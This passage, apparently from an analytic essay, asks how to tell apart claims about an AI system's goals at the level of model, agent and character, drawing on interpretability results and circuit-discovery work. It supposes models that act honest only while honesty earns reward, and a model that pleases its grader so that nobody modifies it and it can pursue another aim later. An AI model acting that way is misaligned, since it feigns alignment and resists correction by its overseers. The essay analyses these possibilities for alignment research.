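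This works only if the second engineer's statement includes the instructions. Without them, "The model looks for cheap flights" is false, because the same model may be writing poetry for someone else.

Two claims about an AI system's goal can conflict even if they concern different levels. Suppose an agent is searching for cheap flights when a fault deletes its instructions. If the goal has become established in the agent's plans and notes, the agent will keep searching or try to recover the instructions. If the model only follows its current instructions, the agent will stop. Engineers who hold these opposing views disagree about something they could test, even though one is describing the agent and the other the model.

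Characters are different again, because a character and its actor can have different goals. An actor playing a miser may be generous, and the miser's wish to keep his money doesn't contradict the actor's wish to please the audience. These wishes are more like the lorry's speed and the worn road surface, which are separate causes of the same accident, than like two descriptions of one cause. Similarly, a model might play an honest assistant because honesty earns reward. "The assistant values honesty" could then predict almost everything the assistant says, until the model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. The test with the broken promise suggests that a model's honesty can depend on its beliefs in this way.

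Researchers may need more than one intervention to distinguish a claim about a component from a claim about the whole model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that when researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. That result fits both "this representation drives the model towards reward" and "the model seeks reward". But if another part of the network could do the same job, researchers could remove the representation and find that the model still sought reward. They would then need to correct the claim about the component but not the claim about the model.

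In "Everything, Everywhere, All at Once" (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that it can be hard to find a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained very small networks to compute simple logical functions and searched for circuits, which are parts of a network that are enough to reproduce its behaviour. They found many circuits in the same network and many ways to interpret a single circuit. Several different algorithms also passed the tests used to check whether an algorithm matches a network's causal structure.

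Whether this supports pluralism about goals depends on why the explanations fit. Two circuits that use different connections imply different results if someone cuts one of those connections, so they can't both be the only route from input to output. Both could be real if the network has a spare route. Two algorithms that pass the same tests might still give different results on a test that nobody has run. They would be like circumference and diameter only if no possible intervention could distinguish them, and passing a limited set of tests doesn't establish that.

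The same caution applies to reward-seeking. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or so that nobody modifies it and it can pursue some other aim later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, because both lead a model to follow the grader for as long as the grader has power over it. These are still rival goals of one model. Changing its beliefs about whether anyone can still modify it might distinguish them, though changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards can't.
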